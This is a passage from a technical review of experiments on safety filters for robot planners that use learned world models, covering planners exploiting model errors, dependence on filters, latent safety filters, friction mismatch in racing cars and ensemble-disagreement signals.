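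The error on Wall came from a mistake in the training data. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the position labels recorded only one. The model learned both, and predicted positions that changed half as much as they should. The planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. This resembles the cart that moves further than its filter expects. Ordinary testing missed the problem here too, because the model's error on held-out data looked normal.

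Tian and colleagues also measured how much of the difference in predicted cost between candidates carried over to their true costs. After 10 rounds, 85 per cent did on average. After 20 rounds, only 44 per cent did, so the planner was by then choosing between candidates mainly on the model's errors.

Exploitation was common but not universal. Seven of the thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner had adversarial rates between 14 and 68 per cent. These seven included all three world models tested and both search methods. The other six had rates of at most 8 per cent, and two of those lost no problems.

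### Defences against adversarial plans

Keeping every action within the range seen in training lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52 to 37 per cent but left it at 16 per cent on Cube, where only 3 per cent of the actions had been out of range. The failing plans on Cube combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly. A filter that only limits the size of each action would pass most of these plans.

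Another approach is to check the model's predictions for signs that a plan will fail. Tian and colleagues tested how well several scores could separate working plans from failing ones among the plans that came after a successful one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The best measure of how unusual the predicted states were scored 0.56 and 0.63. The search had found plans whose predicted final states looked realistic, so those states were of little use for identifying failures.

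Their own defence checks whether a plan's actions match the states predicted for it. The world models predict one state for every five actions. A small extra network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them. If the planned actions have a different sum, the planner penalises the plan. This increased the final plan's success rate on Wall from 39 to 76 per cent and cut the adversarial rate to 10 per cent. On Cube, success rose from 64 to 79 per cent. The check brought no significant gain for planners whose adversarial rates were already low, and in one case success fell from 67 to 52 per cent.

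Replanning also hides many bad plans. The standard test on Wall stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent plan again from wherever it ends up. In this test, the original planner succeeded 88 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent with the check. An agent that misses a door can try again, but replanning helps much less after a mistake that cannot be undone, the kind safety filters are meant to prevent.

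### A planner whose predictions stayed accurate

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) found little sign of exploitation in a planner that searches much less. It starts from a few action sequences suggested by a trained policy and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that raises the predicted reward. On a task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing upright, predicted and actual rewards differed little across three training runs with ten test episodes each. Spieler and Behnke suggest that this was because the model only had to predict a short way ahead and replanning at every step compensated for its errors.

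The amount of search may also matter. In this version, the planner made 75 one-step predictions for each decision. The planner that Tian and colleagues tested made 45,000 for each plan, counting each block of five actions as one step. Spieler and Behnke's planner also collected training data for the model, so the model could learn from errors the planner found. Tian and colleagues' planners searched against models that no longer changed.

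This evidence comes from a single task, on which the planner averaged only 147 points out of 1,000, and it doesn't contradict the results on Wall. Spieler and Behnke report that in some other tasks, searching for longer or predicting further ahead made their planner perform worse, possibly because the model was inaccurate.

Disagreement between several learned estimates can give some warning of such errors. Spieler and Behnke's planner tended to earn less reward on a simulated dog running task in episodes where five networks disagreed more about future reward. Tian and colleagues penalised plans on which five versions of the world model disagreed, and success on the Wall task rose from 39 to 61 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for their own check. Disagreement can miss some errors because networks trained on the same wrong labels can all make the same mistake.

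### Agents that come to depend on a filter

A planner trained with a filter may learn to rely on it for safety. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues tested this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) by training 880 agents and then evaluating each one with and without its filter. Run-time assurance is another name for safety filtering. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The docking filter enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached its target.

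They repeated every set-up with ten random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in training. In some set-ups, they also subtracted a small penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervened. The results below are for one learning algorithm, with a filter that simulates a backup policy:

| Docking task | Penalty for interventions | Success with the filter | Success without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
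| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The agents in the top row depended heavily on the filter. The penalty reduced this dependence in two dimensions, although success with the filter also fell. In three dimensions, the agents trained with the penalty did equally well with and without the filter. In the pendulum task, the same comparison showed no dependence on the filter. Pendulum agents did become dependent in one variant, which recorded the filter's action in the training data as if the agent had chosen it. Those agents kept the pendulum within its limits for all 200 time steps with the filter, but for only 65 on average without it.

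Hamilton and colleagues conclude that dependence is partly due to chance, because some seeds produced it and others did not. They cite the large spread in the results, but the spread in success rates isn't enough to show this, because a success rate of 34 per cent has the same standard deviation whether every agent docks about a third of the time or about a third of the agents always dock and the rest never do.

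Agents can also depend on a filter for safety even if their success rate barely changes without it. In tests of another filter, which uses a safe set defined in advance, agents trained with the filter but no penalty docked in 85 per cent of two-dimensional attempts with the filter and 83 per cent without it. Without the filter, however, they broke the speed limits in about 155 of the 230 time steps in an average attempt. Agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty broke them in about 132 steps, so the filter was probably not the main cause. The reward gave these agents no reason to slow down. Agents trained with both the filter and the penalty broke the limits in only about one step per attempt.

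This matters for a filter with a crude model because a planner that depends on the filter sends it unsafe proposals far more often. In the set-up with the predefined safe set, the filter had to correct unpenalised agents 242 times per attempt and penalised agents about once. Suppose a filter wrongly passes one in 10,000 unsafe proposals from either kind of agent. The unpenalised agents would then get an unsafe action past it about once in 41 attempts, and the penalised agents about once in 9,000. This difference would arise even if neither kind of agent exploited the filter's errors. The experiment measured only dependence, and Hamilton and colleagues left the effects of disturbances and sensor noise to later work.

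### Training and deploying with the same filter

Some researchers accept the planner's dependence on the filter and keep the filter permanently. Wu and colleagues did this with their racing four-legged robots, using a method called S2C. They trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to cause accidents, then trained the planner with that filter in the simulator and deployed the two together.

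In the symmetric race, where both robots have the same task, the S2C planner won 76.5 per cent of games and avoided safety violations in 90 per cent. Wu and colleagues also took four planners trained by other methods and gave them the same filter only at deployment. These planners avoided violations about as often, in 84 to 92 per cent of games, but won only 40 to 54 per cent. They kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting them. In a version with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter at deployment reduced the win rate of the best of these planners from 68 to 46 per cent without making it any safer.

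These figures give some evidence on whether training through an imperfect filter teaches a planner to exploit it. If it did, the S2C planner should have had more violations than planners that used the same filter only at deployment. It had about as many in the symmetric race and far fewer in the attacking and defending game, where it was safe in 88 per cent of games, against 69 to 77 per cent for the others. But a violation lost the game immediately, so the planner had little to gain from exploiting the filter's mistakes. The planners were also trained differently, and the filter was trained in a simulator of the same game, so its model was not deliberately crude.

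*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains the filter and the planner at the same time. The filter learns from a store of past experience that includes unsafe and nearly unsafe situations. If the planner finds an action that the filter wrongly passes, the resulting accident can go into the store and help correct the filter, which is not possible if the filter is frozen before training begins.

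On a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, this method reached a safety rate of 99.95 per cent while the robot walked near a region it had to avoid. The planner kept 97 per cent of the reward it earned without a filter. When no safe action exists, the filter looks for the action with the least predicted harm. After a strong push, for example, the robot stops balancing and falls away from a person. Zhang and colleagues' performance guarantee, like Oh and colleagues', requires a perfect filter, so it doesn't cover the learned filter they use.

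### Exploiting a separate filter's model

Most of the planners that exploited a model exploited the one they planned with, which is different from exploiting a filter's cruder model. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, an error that lowers a plan's predicted cost makes the planner more likely to choose that plan, so every round of search favours such errors. A filter's errors don't affect how the planner scores a plan. The planner benefits from them only if they let through an action that earns more reward, as the shortcut across the polished floor did.

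A planner could therefore get harmful actions past a filter much less often than the adversarial rate of 52 per cent, since exploiting many of the filter's errors would earn it no reward. A planner with a better model might also foresee the accident and avoid it, if its reward penalises accidents.

Few experiments appear to have tested directly whether a planner learns to seek out a simple filter's errors. The experiment with the flexible robot arm never varied the filter's model. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with a barrier filter built on a reduced-order model, but only to see which was safer and earned more reward.

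A direct test would use a single task in which some unsafe actions earn high reward, and vary only the filter's model, from exact to crude. At each level, it would compare a planner trained through the filter with one that had never encountered it. If the planner trained through the filter had more accidents, and the difference grew as the filter's model became cruder, that would be good evidence of exploitation.

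## Experiments on filters that share the planner's learned model

One way to close the model gap is to give the filter the planner's world model. The planner then can't predict a harm that the filter's model can't represent. However, the filter also has every error the planner's model has, and a world model that works well for a task may leave out things that matter only for safety.

### How a latent safety filter works

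A latent safety filter makes its decisions from a world model's latent. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one to prevent failures that are hard to write down as equations, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. It has four learned parts:

- The encoder turns images and the robot's own measurements into a latent z.
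- The latent dynamics model predicts the next latent z′ from z and an action.
- The failure classifier gives a number ℓ(z), which is negative if the latent matches a failure, such as sweets on the table. It learns from labelled recordings.
- The safety value V(z) is negative if the robot can no longer avoid a failure, whatever it does.

The safety value obeys

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)},

where the maximum is over all available actions. In words, V is the lowest number the classifier will give from now on if the robot does its best to keep that number high. Suppose a robot has jerked the bag upwards, and even the best actions lead to classifier outputs of 0.8 now, 0.3 at the next step and −0.2 after that. The value is already −0.2, although nothing has spilled yet.

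A latent contains hundreds of numbers or more, too many to calculate V exactly, so Nakamura and colleagues estimate it by reinforcement learning inside the world model. Starting from the latent of a recorded image, the learning algorithm tries actions in the world model and learns both V and a backup policy from the predicted outcomes. This requires no further accidents on the real robot, but the recordings must already include some, because the filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict.

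The filter predicts the latent state that would follow the planner's action. It allows the action if that state's value is above a small threshold, and otherwise switches to the backup policy.

### Tests with a car, a bag of sweets and three blocks

Nakamura and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated car steering around a round obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The latent filter, which works from images, correctly classified 97.6 per cent of states as safe or unsafe, against 98.0 per cent for a filter trained on the car's exact position and heading. When the training data contained no right turns, the latent filter also classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

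In the main experiment, a robot arm picked up an open bag of Skittles. The world model had learned from 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets. One planner was deliberately poor. It had learned from demonstrations in which the bag's opening was sealed, so it lifted the bag by its closed end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of a single sweet. The filter didn't hinder a good planner, which spilled one sweet in total with or without it.

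This is good evidence that a latent filter can work on a real robot, but it doesn't test sharing, because both planners turned images directly into movements and had no world model to share. In a separate simulated task, the planner had learned its behaviour inside a world model that the filter also used. An arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. Red blocks fell in 18 of 50 runs without the filter and in 10 of 50 with it, and the proportion of runs that lifted the green block safely rose from 64 to 80 per cent.

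The shared model was useful because the problem came partly from the planner's trade-off between safety and its task. The planner's reward penalized knocking blocks over, but it had learned to lift the green block even when a red one would fall. A filter that evaluates only safety can correct that. If the world model had wrongly predicted that the red blocks would stay upright, the filter would have made the same mistake.

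### When safe and unsafe states have the same latent

If two states have the same latent, a filter that uses only the latent and the proposed action must make the same decision in both. If the action is safe in one state and unsafe in the other, the filter must either pass it where it is unsafe or refuse it where it is safe. A better classifier or safety value can't prevent this error.

The usual way of training world models doesn't rule this out. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that a model can reach the lowest possible training loss while its encoder discards everything unstable about a system. Suppose one quantity doubles at every step and another halves. An encoder that keeps only the halving quantity can predict its next latent perfectly, even though the doubling quantity is the one that needs control.

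In a simulated pole-balancing task, Toso and colleagues designed a simple feedback controller from a world model trained in the usual way. The controller failed in all ten trials. Planners that searched using the same model succeeded in nine or ten out of ten, so the latent still contained much of the necessary information. When they also trained the model to reconstruct each of the robot's actions from the latents before and after it, the feedback controller succeeded every time. This extra training encourages the encoder to keep information about whatever the actions can influence, but does much less to preserve information about a fixed obstacle.

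Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, show that a filter can fail badly even if its model predicts every latent correctly. They simulated a pole balanced on a cart, with an encoder that kept only the pole's angle and rate of turn. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on the cart's position or speed, so the angle and rate of turn are enough to predict the next latent.

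Two runs began with the same tilt, but the cart started at rest in the middle of the track in one, and 1.5 m from the middle and moving at 0.5 m/s in the other. The latents and commands were identical throughout, yet the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds respectively. A monitor comparing predicted latents with observed ones would have found no difference between the runs.

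A fibre is the set of states that share a latent. Let h measure true safety, with negative values in a failure. The fibre defect D is the largest drop in h from a chosen reference state on a fibre to any other reachable state on the same fibre. In the cart example, the defect is infinite because a cart with an upright pole can roll any distance without changing the latent. Therefore, no function of the latent can certify that the cart is safe.

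If what the encoder discards tends to die away, the defect stays finite. Mootz and colleagues prove that a control barrier function on the latent then guarantees

h ≥ −(Lγ/α + D),

where D is now the largest defect on any reachable fibre. The bound γ limits the error in predicting how the latent changes, L limits how steeply the barrier function varies, and α is the constant in the barrier condition. The barrier function must also not overstate safety at the reference states. To keep h from falling below zero, the designer has to build both Lγ/α and D into the filter as a margin. A margin based only on prediction error covers Lγ/α and leaves out D.

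The cart experiments suggest that prediction error and fibre defect are largely unrelated. Mootz and colleagues trained 60 small encoders, half of them with a requirement that the cart's position be recoverable from the latent. With this requirement, the average prediction error was, if anything, higher (1.29 against 0.96), but the median estimated fibre defect was much lower (0.03 against 0.80).

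With the extra requirement, 29 of 30 encoders had some region where the estimated margins left room for a safety guarantee, while none of the 29 usable encoders without it had such a region. The encoders without the requirement didn't necessarily behave less safely, since 59 of all 60 encoders kept the cart on its track. The encoders received the cart's true state instead of images, so the experiment was much easier than the problem a robot with a camera faces.

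### Counting the refusals that a latent forces

A designer usually can't calculate the fibre defect for a camera-based robot, because the calculation requires the true state. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) replace the defect with a count based on recorded actions, each labelled safe or hazardous according to what happened next.

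A neural network gives almost every image a slightly different latent, so two recordings rarely match exactly. Mootz and colleagues therefore group recordings with similar latents and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe recordings that lie in a cell with at least one hazard.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 safe actions, 600 in cells without hazards and 400 in cells that also contain a hazard. The overlap is 40 per cent. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse every mixed cell to avoid all the recorded hazards, so it also refuses those 400 safe actions, but it can accept the other 600. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse if it accepts no recorded hazard.

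The figure depends on the size of the cells, because larger cells are more likely to contain a hazard. It is useful for comparing latents at the same resolution, but it doesn't predict how often a deployed filter will refuse safe actions, because a trained classifier can make different decisions within one cell.

### A maze with a block

Mootz and colleagues tested this in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. At the start of each episode, the simulator places a block in one of the maze's seven open squares, where it stays. The encoders receive the ball's position and velocity and two consecutive camera images, and only the images show the block.

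Each action consists of five pushes. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes instead. An action is hazardous if it causes the ball to touch the block or a wall, including while the ball brakes afterwards. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions.

The researchers compared filters on three latents:

- The planner's latent comes from Toso and colleagues' world model, trained without safety labels.
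- The jointly trained latent comes from the same kind of model, with predicting the safety labels added to its training.
- The separate safety latent comes from a small encoder trained only on safety, beside an unchanged world model. It has 20 numbers, against 192 in each of the others.

For the main comparison, they trained the same small classifier on each latent to give every action a danger score. The filter refuses actions that score at or above a threshold, which they set by conformal calibration at the 11th lowest score among 598 hazards kept out of training. If a new hazard comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at most an 11 in 599 chance (just under 2 per cent) of scoring below the threshold and getting through.

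This let Mootz and colleagues compare refusals at nearly equal rates of false acceptance:

| Measure | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety latent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |

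The filter on the planner's latent made more false refusals than the one on the separate latent, and it accepted five times as many of the hazards caused by the block. Calibration didn't reveal this weakness because it limits only the average miss rate over all hazards, and most hazards involved walls. A filter can therefore meet its 2 per cent target while missing 15 per cent of a less common kind of hazard.

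The scene pairs tested whether each latent retained information about the block. Both scenes in a pair had the same ball position, velocity and action, but the block's position differed, making the action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs, refusing both in 484 and accepting both in 116. The camera images showed the block, so the encoder must have discarded that information. A likely reason is Toso and colleagues' training method, because no push can move the block.

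Adding safety labels to the world model's training changed little. The jointly trained filter distinguished only a tenth of the pairs and blocked slightly more of the safe actions. Sharing a model didn't work well in this maze even when safety was part of the training, although weighting the two training objectives differently might have helped.

The missing block doesn't explain the whole difference in refusals. Mootz and colleagues also trained the classifier on the full state, including the block's exact position, and that filter refused 26 per cent of safe actions, much closer to the 30 per cent for the planner's latent than to the 16 per cent for the separate encoder's. The separate encoder must also have encoded information in a way that made hazards easier for a small classifier to learn. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers allowed a miss rate of 20 per cent. All three filters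 then refused about 4 per cent of safe actions.

### Running the planner with each filter

Mootz and colleagues then ran the planner for 150 episodes with each filter. An episode ended at the first contact. The block cut the goal off from the start in 41 of the 150 episodes, so the figures for goals reached and for episodes in which the filter stopped the planner cover only the other 109.

| Filter | Goals reached | Planner stopped | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
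| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Full state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner's latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety latent | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate safety latent, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and the share of episodes with contact fell from 48 to 7 per cent. The filter on the planner's latent stopped the planner so often that it reached only 39 per cent of its goals.

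However, the filter with the separate encoder allowed more wall contacts than any other filter, and more contacts in total than the filter on the planner's latent. Part of the reason is that it let the ball keep moving, and a stopped ball can't hit anything. But the full-state filter allowed just as much progress with half as many wall contacts (3 per cent against 6), so progress doesn't account for all of them. That difference is only four or five episodes, too few for a firm conclusion. In these runs the separate filter also used a different classifier, which refused 19 per cent of safe actions in the recorded data.

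The planner used the original world model in every run, so its latent didn't contain the block either. The filter's small encoder retained information that the planner's much larger one had lost, so the model gap was reversed. Whether a smaller model is cruder in the ways that matter for safety depends on what its training makes it retain.

These results come from one maze and one world model, with a single training run for each of the two larger latents. The 2 per cent limit doesn't cover the planner runs, because the calibration used random actions and a planner's proposals aren't random. Similarly, an error bound measured with small commands didn't protect the cart from a new planner's large ones. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the limit to planned actions for future work.

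### Dangers that the sensors don't show

A separate encoder can recover information that the planner's encoder discards, but only if the sensors measured it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studied two versions of this problem on a real robot arm. In an estimation gap, the observations don't show whether the system is already failing. In a prediction gap, they show a failure once it happens but don't give enough warning.

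One experiment tested an estimation gap by having the arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C, but an ordinary camera can't measure temperature. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it had a thermal camera as well as an ordinary one, but failed to lift it in 17 of 20 with the ordinary camera alone.

The camera-only filter often intervened before the wax overheated, but its backup policy left the pan on the hotplate. The filter's world model tended to predict overheating even when the arm lifted the pan, which gave the backup policy little basis for choosing to lift it. A filter with a bad model can correctly block an action and still replace it with one that is no better.

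Kim and colleagues partly solved this by training a world model to predict thermal images from ordinary ones. The filter then needed only the ordinary camera in operation, and it lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It couldn't measure the temperature, so it tended to intervene earlier than necessary and at less consistent temperatures.

One experiment tested a prediction gap with an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can detect spilled rice but can't detect beforehand whether the bottle contains any. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20 per cent for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

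The researchers then calibrated both filters to accept about 12 per cent of spills. When the bottle was full, the robot spilled rice in 14 per cent of trials with either filter. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed pouring in 60 per cent of trials and the camera-only filter in 18 per cent. As in the maze, calibration controlled false acceptances but caused many false refusals. A different encoder using the same camera wouldn't have helped, because the images didn't show what was in the bottle.

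### Shared errors and separate blind spots

In a common-cause failure, a single fault disables several protections at once. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that a filter can fail together with the planner if both use the same corrupted camera stream, map or latent. They recommend that layers of protection use partly independent observations and models. *Physical AI* extends the point to hardware, where a voltage fault can cause errors in components that are otherwise isolated from each other.

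A filter catches more of the hazards the planner misses when the errors in their models are independent. Suppose the planner's model misses 10% of hazards. A filter with the same model misses the same ones, so 10% get past both. If the filter has a separate model that also misses 10%, and the errors are independent, only 1% get past both. Real systems fall between these two cases. For example, the separate encoder in the maze received the same images as the planner, so a dirty lens could have caused errors in both.

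Sharing the model also removes a protection against planners that exploit model errors, because the same error can make a plan look both efficient and safe. For example, if the world model wrongly predicts that a ball can pass through a thin wall, the planner may choose that shortcut, and the filter will predict no collision. None of these experiments measured how often this happens. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) points out that errors can also reach the filter through training, because a safety value learned from a world model can inherit the model's mistakes. The filter in that paper becomes more cautious when its predictions turn out to be wrong.

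Separate models also have drawbacks. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared filters whose encoders stayed fixed with filters whose encoders kept learning during safety training. Across three simulated tasks, the extra training increased violations for only 2 of 18 filters. But in the task where a car had to reach a goal among hazards, it made the car reach the goal less often with five of the six filters. With one of these, violations fell from 73 to 49 per episode, but the success rate fell from 86 to 32 per cent.

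Changing the encoder also made the existing world model unusable for the filter, because that model was trained to predict the old encoder's latents. Engineers then have to train another dynamics model or use a filter that scores actions without predicting the next latent. Tabbara and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the encoder. In a task with a humanoid robot, one fixed encoder led to 8.1 violations per episode when the filter predicted the next latent and 1.9 when it scored the action directly. With another, predicting the next latent led to fewer violations, 1.9 against 3.5. So an encoder that captures danger well may be a poor basis for predicting motion.

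A designer could also run a filter on each model and refuse any action that either filter rejects. With the thresholds from the maze, the combined filter would accept at most 1.8 per cent of recorded hazards, and fewer if the two filters tended to miss different ones. It would also refuse between 30 and 46 per cent of safe actions, depending on how much the filters' refusals overlapped. Relaxing both thresholds could recover some of those actions, but the benefit would depend on how often both models are wrong about the same hazard.

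## Experiments on filters whose predictions are made wrong

The maze and robot-arm tests mostly used conditions like those in the filters' training data. Other researchers have built a filter and then changed the system it protects, so that the filter's predictions are wrong in a known way.

### A racing car with less grip than its filter assumes

In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) built a filter for a small simulated racing car on a track with obstacles. The filter adjusts how fast the steering and acceleration commands change, rather than the commands themselves, so it can enforce the actuators' limits exactly. Neural networks learned both the car's dynamics and the barrier function. In the barrier's training data, a state counted as safe only if the learned dynamics predicted that at least one of 22 emergency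 manoeuvres would avoid a collision.

All the training data came from a car with a friction coefficient of 1.0. Vamsi and colleagues then lowered the friction without retraining anything. The planner samples possible paths and picks the best one. A run counts as unsafe if the car hits something or leaves the track.

| Friction | Track layouts | Unsafe, planner alone | Unsafe, with filter | Goals, planner alone | Goals, with filter |
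| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 (as modelled) | 200 | 12 | 0 | 168 | 169 |
| 0.85 | 16 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.70 | 16 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

The filter probably still helped because it leaves some grip unused. One of its conditions limits the predicted sideways acceleration to 80 per cent of what the modelled tyres can deliver, or 0.8 g. The real tyres can still deliver that much with friction at 0.85, but not at 0.70, where the filtered car had its only unsafe run. The filter also keeps the barrier function above 0.2 instead of zero, a margin meant to cover errors in fitting the network.

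The planner also made more mistakes as the friction fell, so the filter had more to correct. An only roughly correct barrier can still stop a car from heading straight for an obstacle. Nothing suggests that the planner had the new friction value, so this did not test a planner whose model is better than its filter's.

The filter can relax its safety conditions, at a penalty, when no permitted action meets them all. It did so in 0.16 per cent of steps in a set of runs with the correct friction, and in 1.4 and 1.0 per cent at the two lower friction values. Vamsi and colleagues describe this relaxation as absorbing the model error. It keeps the optimisation solvable, but the action carried out in those steps violates at least one of the safety conditions.

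Sixteen layouts are too few to measure a failure rate. Even with no unsafe runs in 16, the true rate could be as high as 17 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Vamsi and colleagues report p = 0.07 for the difference at the lowest friction. Under the paired test they use for their main result, this p-value is possible only if the filtered car's one unsafe run came on a layout that the planner alone drove safely, so the filter may have caused that accident.

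The same simulations, with friction back at 1.0, include a filter with a hand-written barrier function and a much cruder kinematic model, which ignores tyre slip and actuator lag. At 3.5 m/s, the planner was unsafe on 1 of 200 layouts without a filter and on 58 with this one. At 4 m/s, the figures were 12 and 70. Vamsi and colleagues blame the kinematic model. The results show that a filter with a crude model can be much worse than no filter, but they don't isolate the model's effect, because the two filters also differ in other ways.

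The learned filter fails at 6 m/s even when the friction value is correct. The front tyres reach their maximum grip, the filter's estimate of how steering affects safety changes sign, and the filter steers the car into the wall.

### How much friction error a filter can tolerate

Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, varied the error more systematically. Their filter takes the friction coefficient as an input, so they could make it assume any value. They simulated all 81 combinations of nine true and nine assumed values, 30 times each. They deliberately used a poor planner, which left the track in every run without a filter.

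With the correct value, the filter kept the car on the track in every run. It also tolerated errors of about 0.10 in either direction. Larger errors caused many failures:

| True friction | Assumed friction | Runs that left the track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |

When the filter's friction value was off by 0.30 from the same true value of 0.92, about 90 per cent of runs failed, whether the value was too high or too low. A filter that assumes too much grip intervenes too little, while one that assumes too little intervenes more, but its corrections suit a car with less grip and can take the car off the track. Underestimating friction makes a car slower but is safe when it only has to brake in a straight line, which isn't necessarily true when it also has to steer.

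Sahin and colleagues' filter did much worse than Vamsi and colleagues' filter with a comparable error in its model. A likely reason is that Sahin and colleagues' system relied more on its filter, so the error mattered more. The filter had to correct the planner in about three-quarters of all steps, whereas Vamsi and colleagues' planner was safe in most runs by itself.

Sahin and colleagues also tested the filter on a full-size electric car, with a professional driver told to drive out of the marked corridor. The filter changed the driver's commands 84 per cent of the time, and the car never left the corridor. The measured friction was 0.92, and the researchers set the filter's friction value to 0.80, 0.85, 0.92 or 1.00. All of these lie within the range that was safe in simulation. They didn't test the car with 0.72 or 1.12, the nearest values that failed in simulation.

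An error in a model's structure can be worse than an error in its parameters. *Event-Driven Safe Control of a Black-Box Balancing Wheel with Friction-Gated Actuation* (2026) tested two controllers on a simulated wheel that drives by shifting a mass, with 300 runs for each kind of error. Errors in the assumed size of one response only lengthened the wheel's turns. But when an off-centre mass made the wheel keep gaining speed, both controllers broke the safety limits in at least 99 per cent of runs, because their tables of stopping distances were based on a different kind of response.

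### Disagreement among several models

A filter with a wrong model could limit the damage if it had a signal that its predictions were unreliable. One possible signal is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses this signal in a filter called UNISafe.

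In one example, a world model was trained on data in which a simulated car never entered a certain danger zone. For that zone, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A latent safety filter trained on such predictions would then rate driving into the zone as safe.

Each network in UNISafe's ensemble predicts the next latent as a probability distribution. The filter measures the spread of the combined predictions and subtracts the average spread of the individual ones. The result measures how much the networks' predictions differ from each other, which tends to be large where data are scarce. Ordinary randomness adds little to it, because each network learns to include that randomness in its own predicted distribution.

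Seo and colleagues set the threshold for disagreement using recordings kept out of training, so that disagreement rarely exceeds it in familiar situations. They count every prediction above the threshold as a failure, as they do a collision. The safety value therefore falls before the robot reaches unfamiliar territory, and the backup policy learns to avoid that territory. The calibration limits false alarms on familiar data but not the number of wrong predictions that go undetected.

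In their main simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. They ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga. They replayed 50 sequences of commands that had brought the tower down, and UNISafe had fewer failures than the ordinary latent filter. In both experiments, the networks lacked data about some situations, but the physics was the same as in training. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even in situations the ensemble treats as familiar.

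Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found another case where disagreement between networks fails to reveal errors. They had world models predict 50 steps ahead in four simulated movement tasks. From unfamiliar starting states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its normal level, while the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The predictions appeared to drift towards situations common in the training data, where the networks agree. The models also overestimated future reward. If most of the training data is safe, a safety value learned from such predictions could also be too optimistic.

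### Inconsistency in the safety value

Another signal comes from the safety value. The filter estimates how safe the planner's action is before the robot carries it out, then calculates an updated estimate from the new observation one step later. If the updated estimate is lower, the original was too optimistic. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses the size of the drop as an error score. Its filter, ACoFi, requires a larger safety margin when recent scores have been high.

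It sets the margin by adaptive conformal inference, a method for data whose source may change over time. The margin is a high quantile of past scores, and a number a determines which one: the filter uses the quantile at level 1 − a. After each step it updates a by the rule

a(t+1) = a(t) + λ(α − miss(t)).

Here miss(t) is 1 if the latest score exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, α is the share of misses the designer accepts, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers a by 0.04, which raises the quantile level. A step without a miss raises a by 0.01. The two effects balance when one step in five is a miss.

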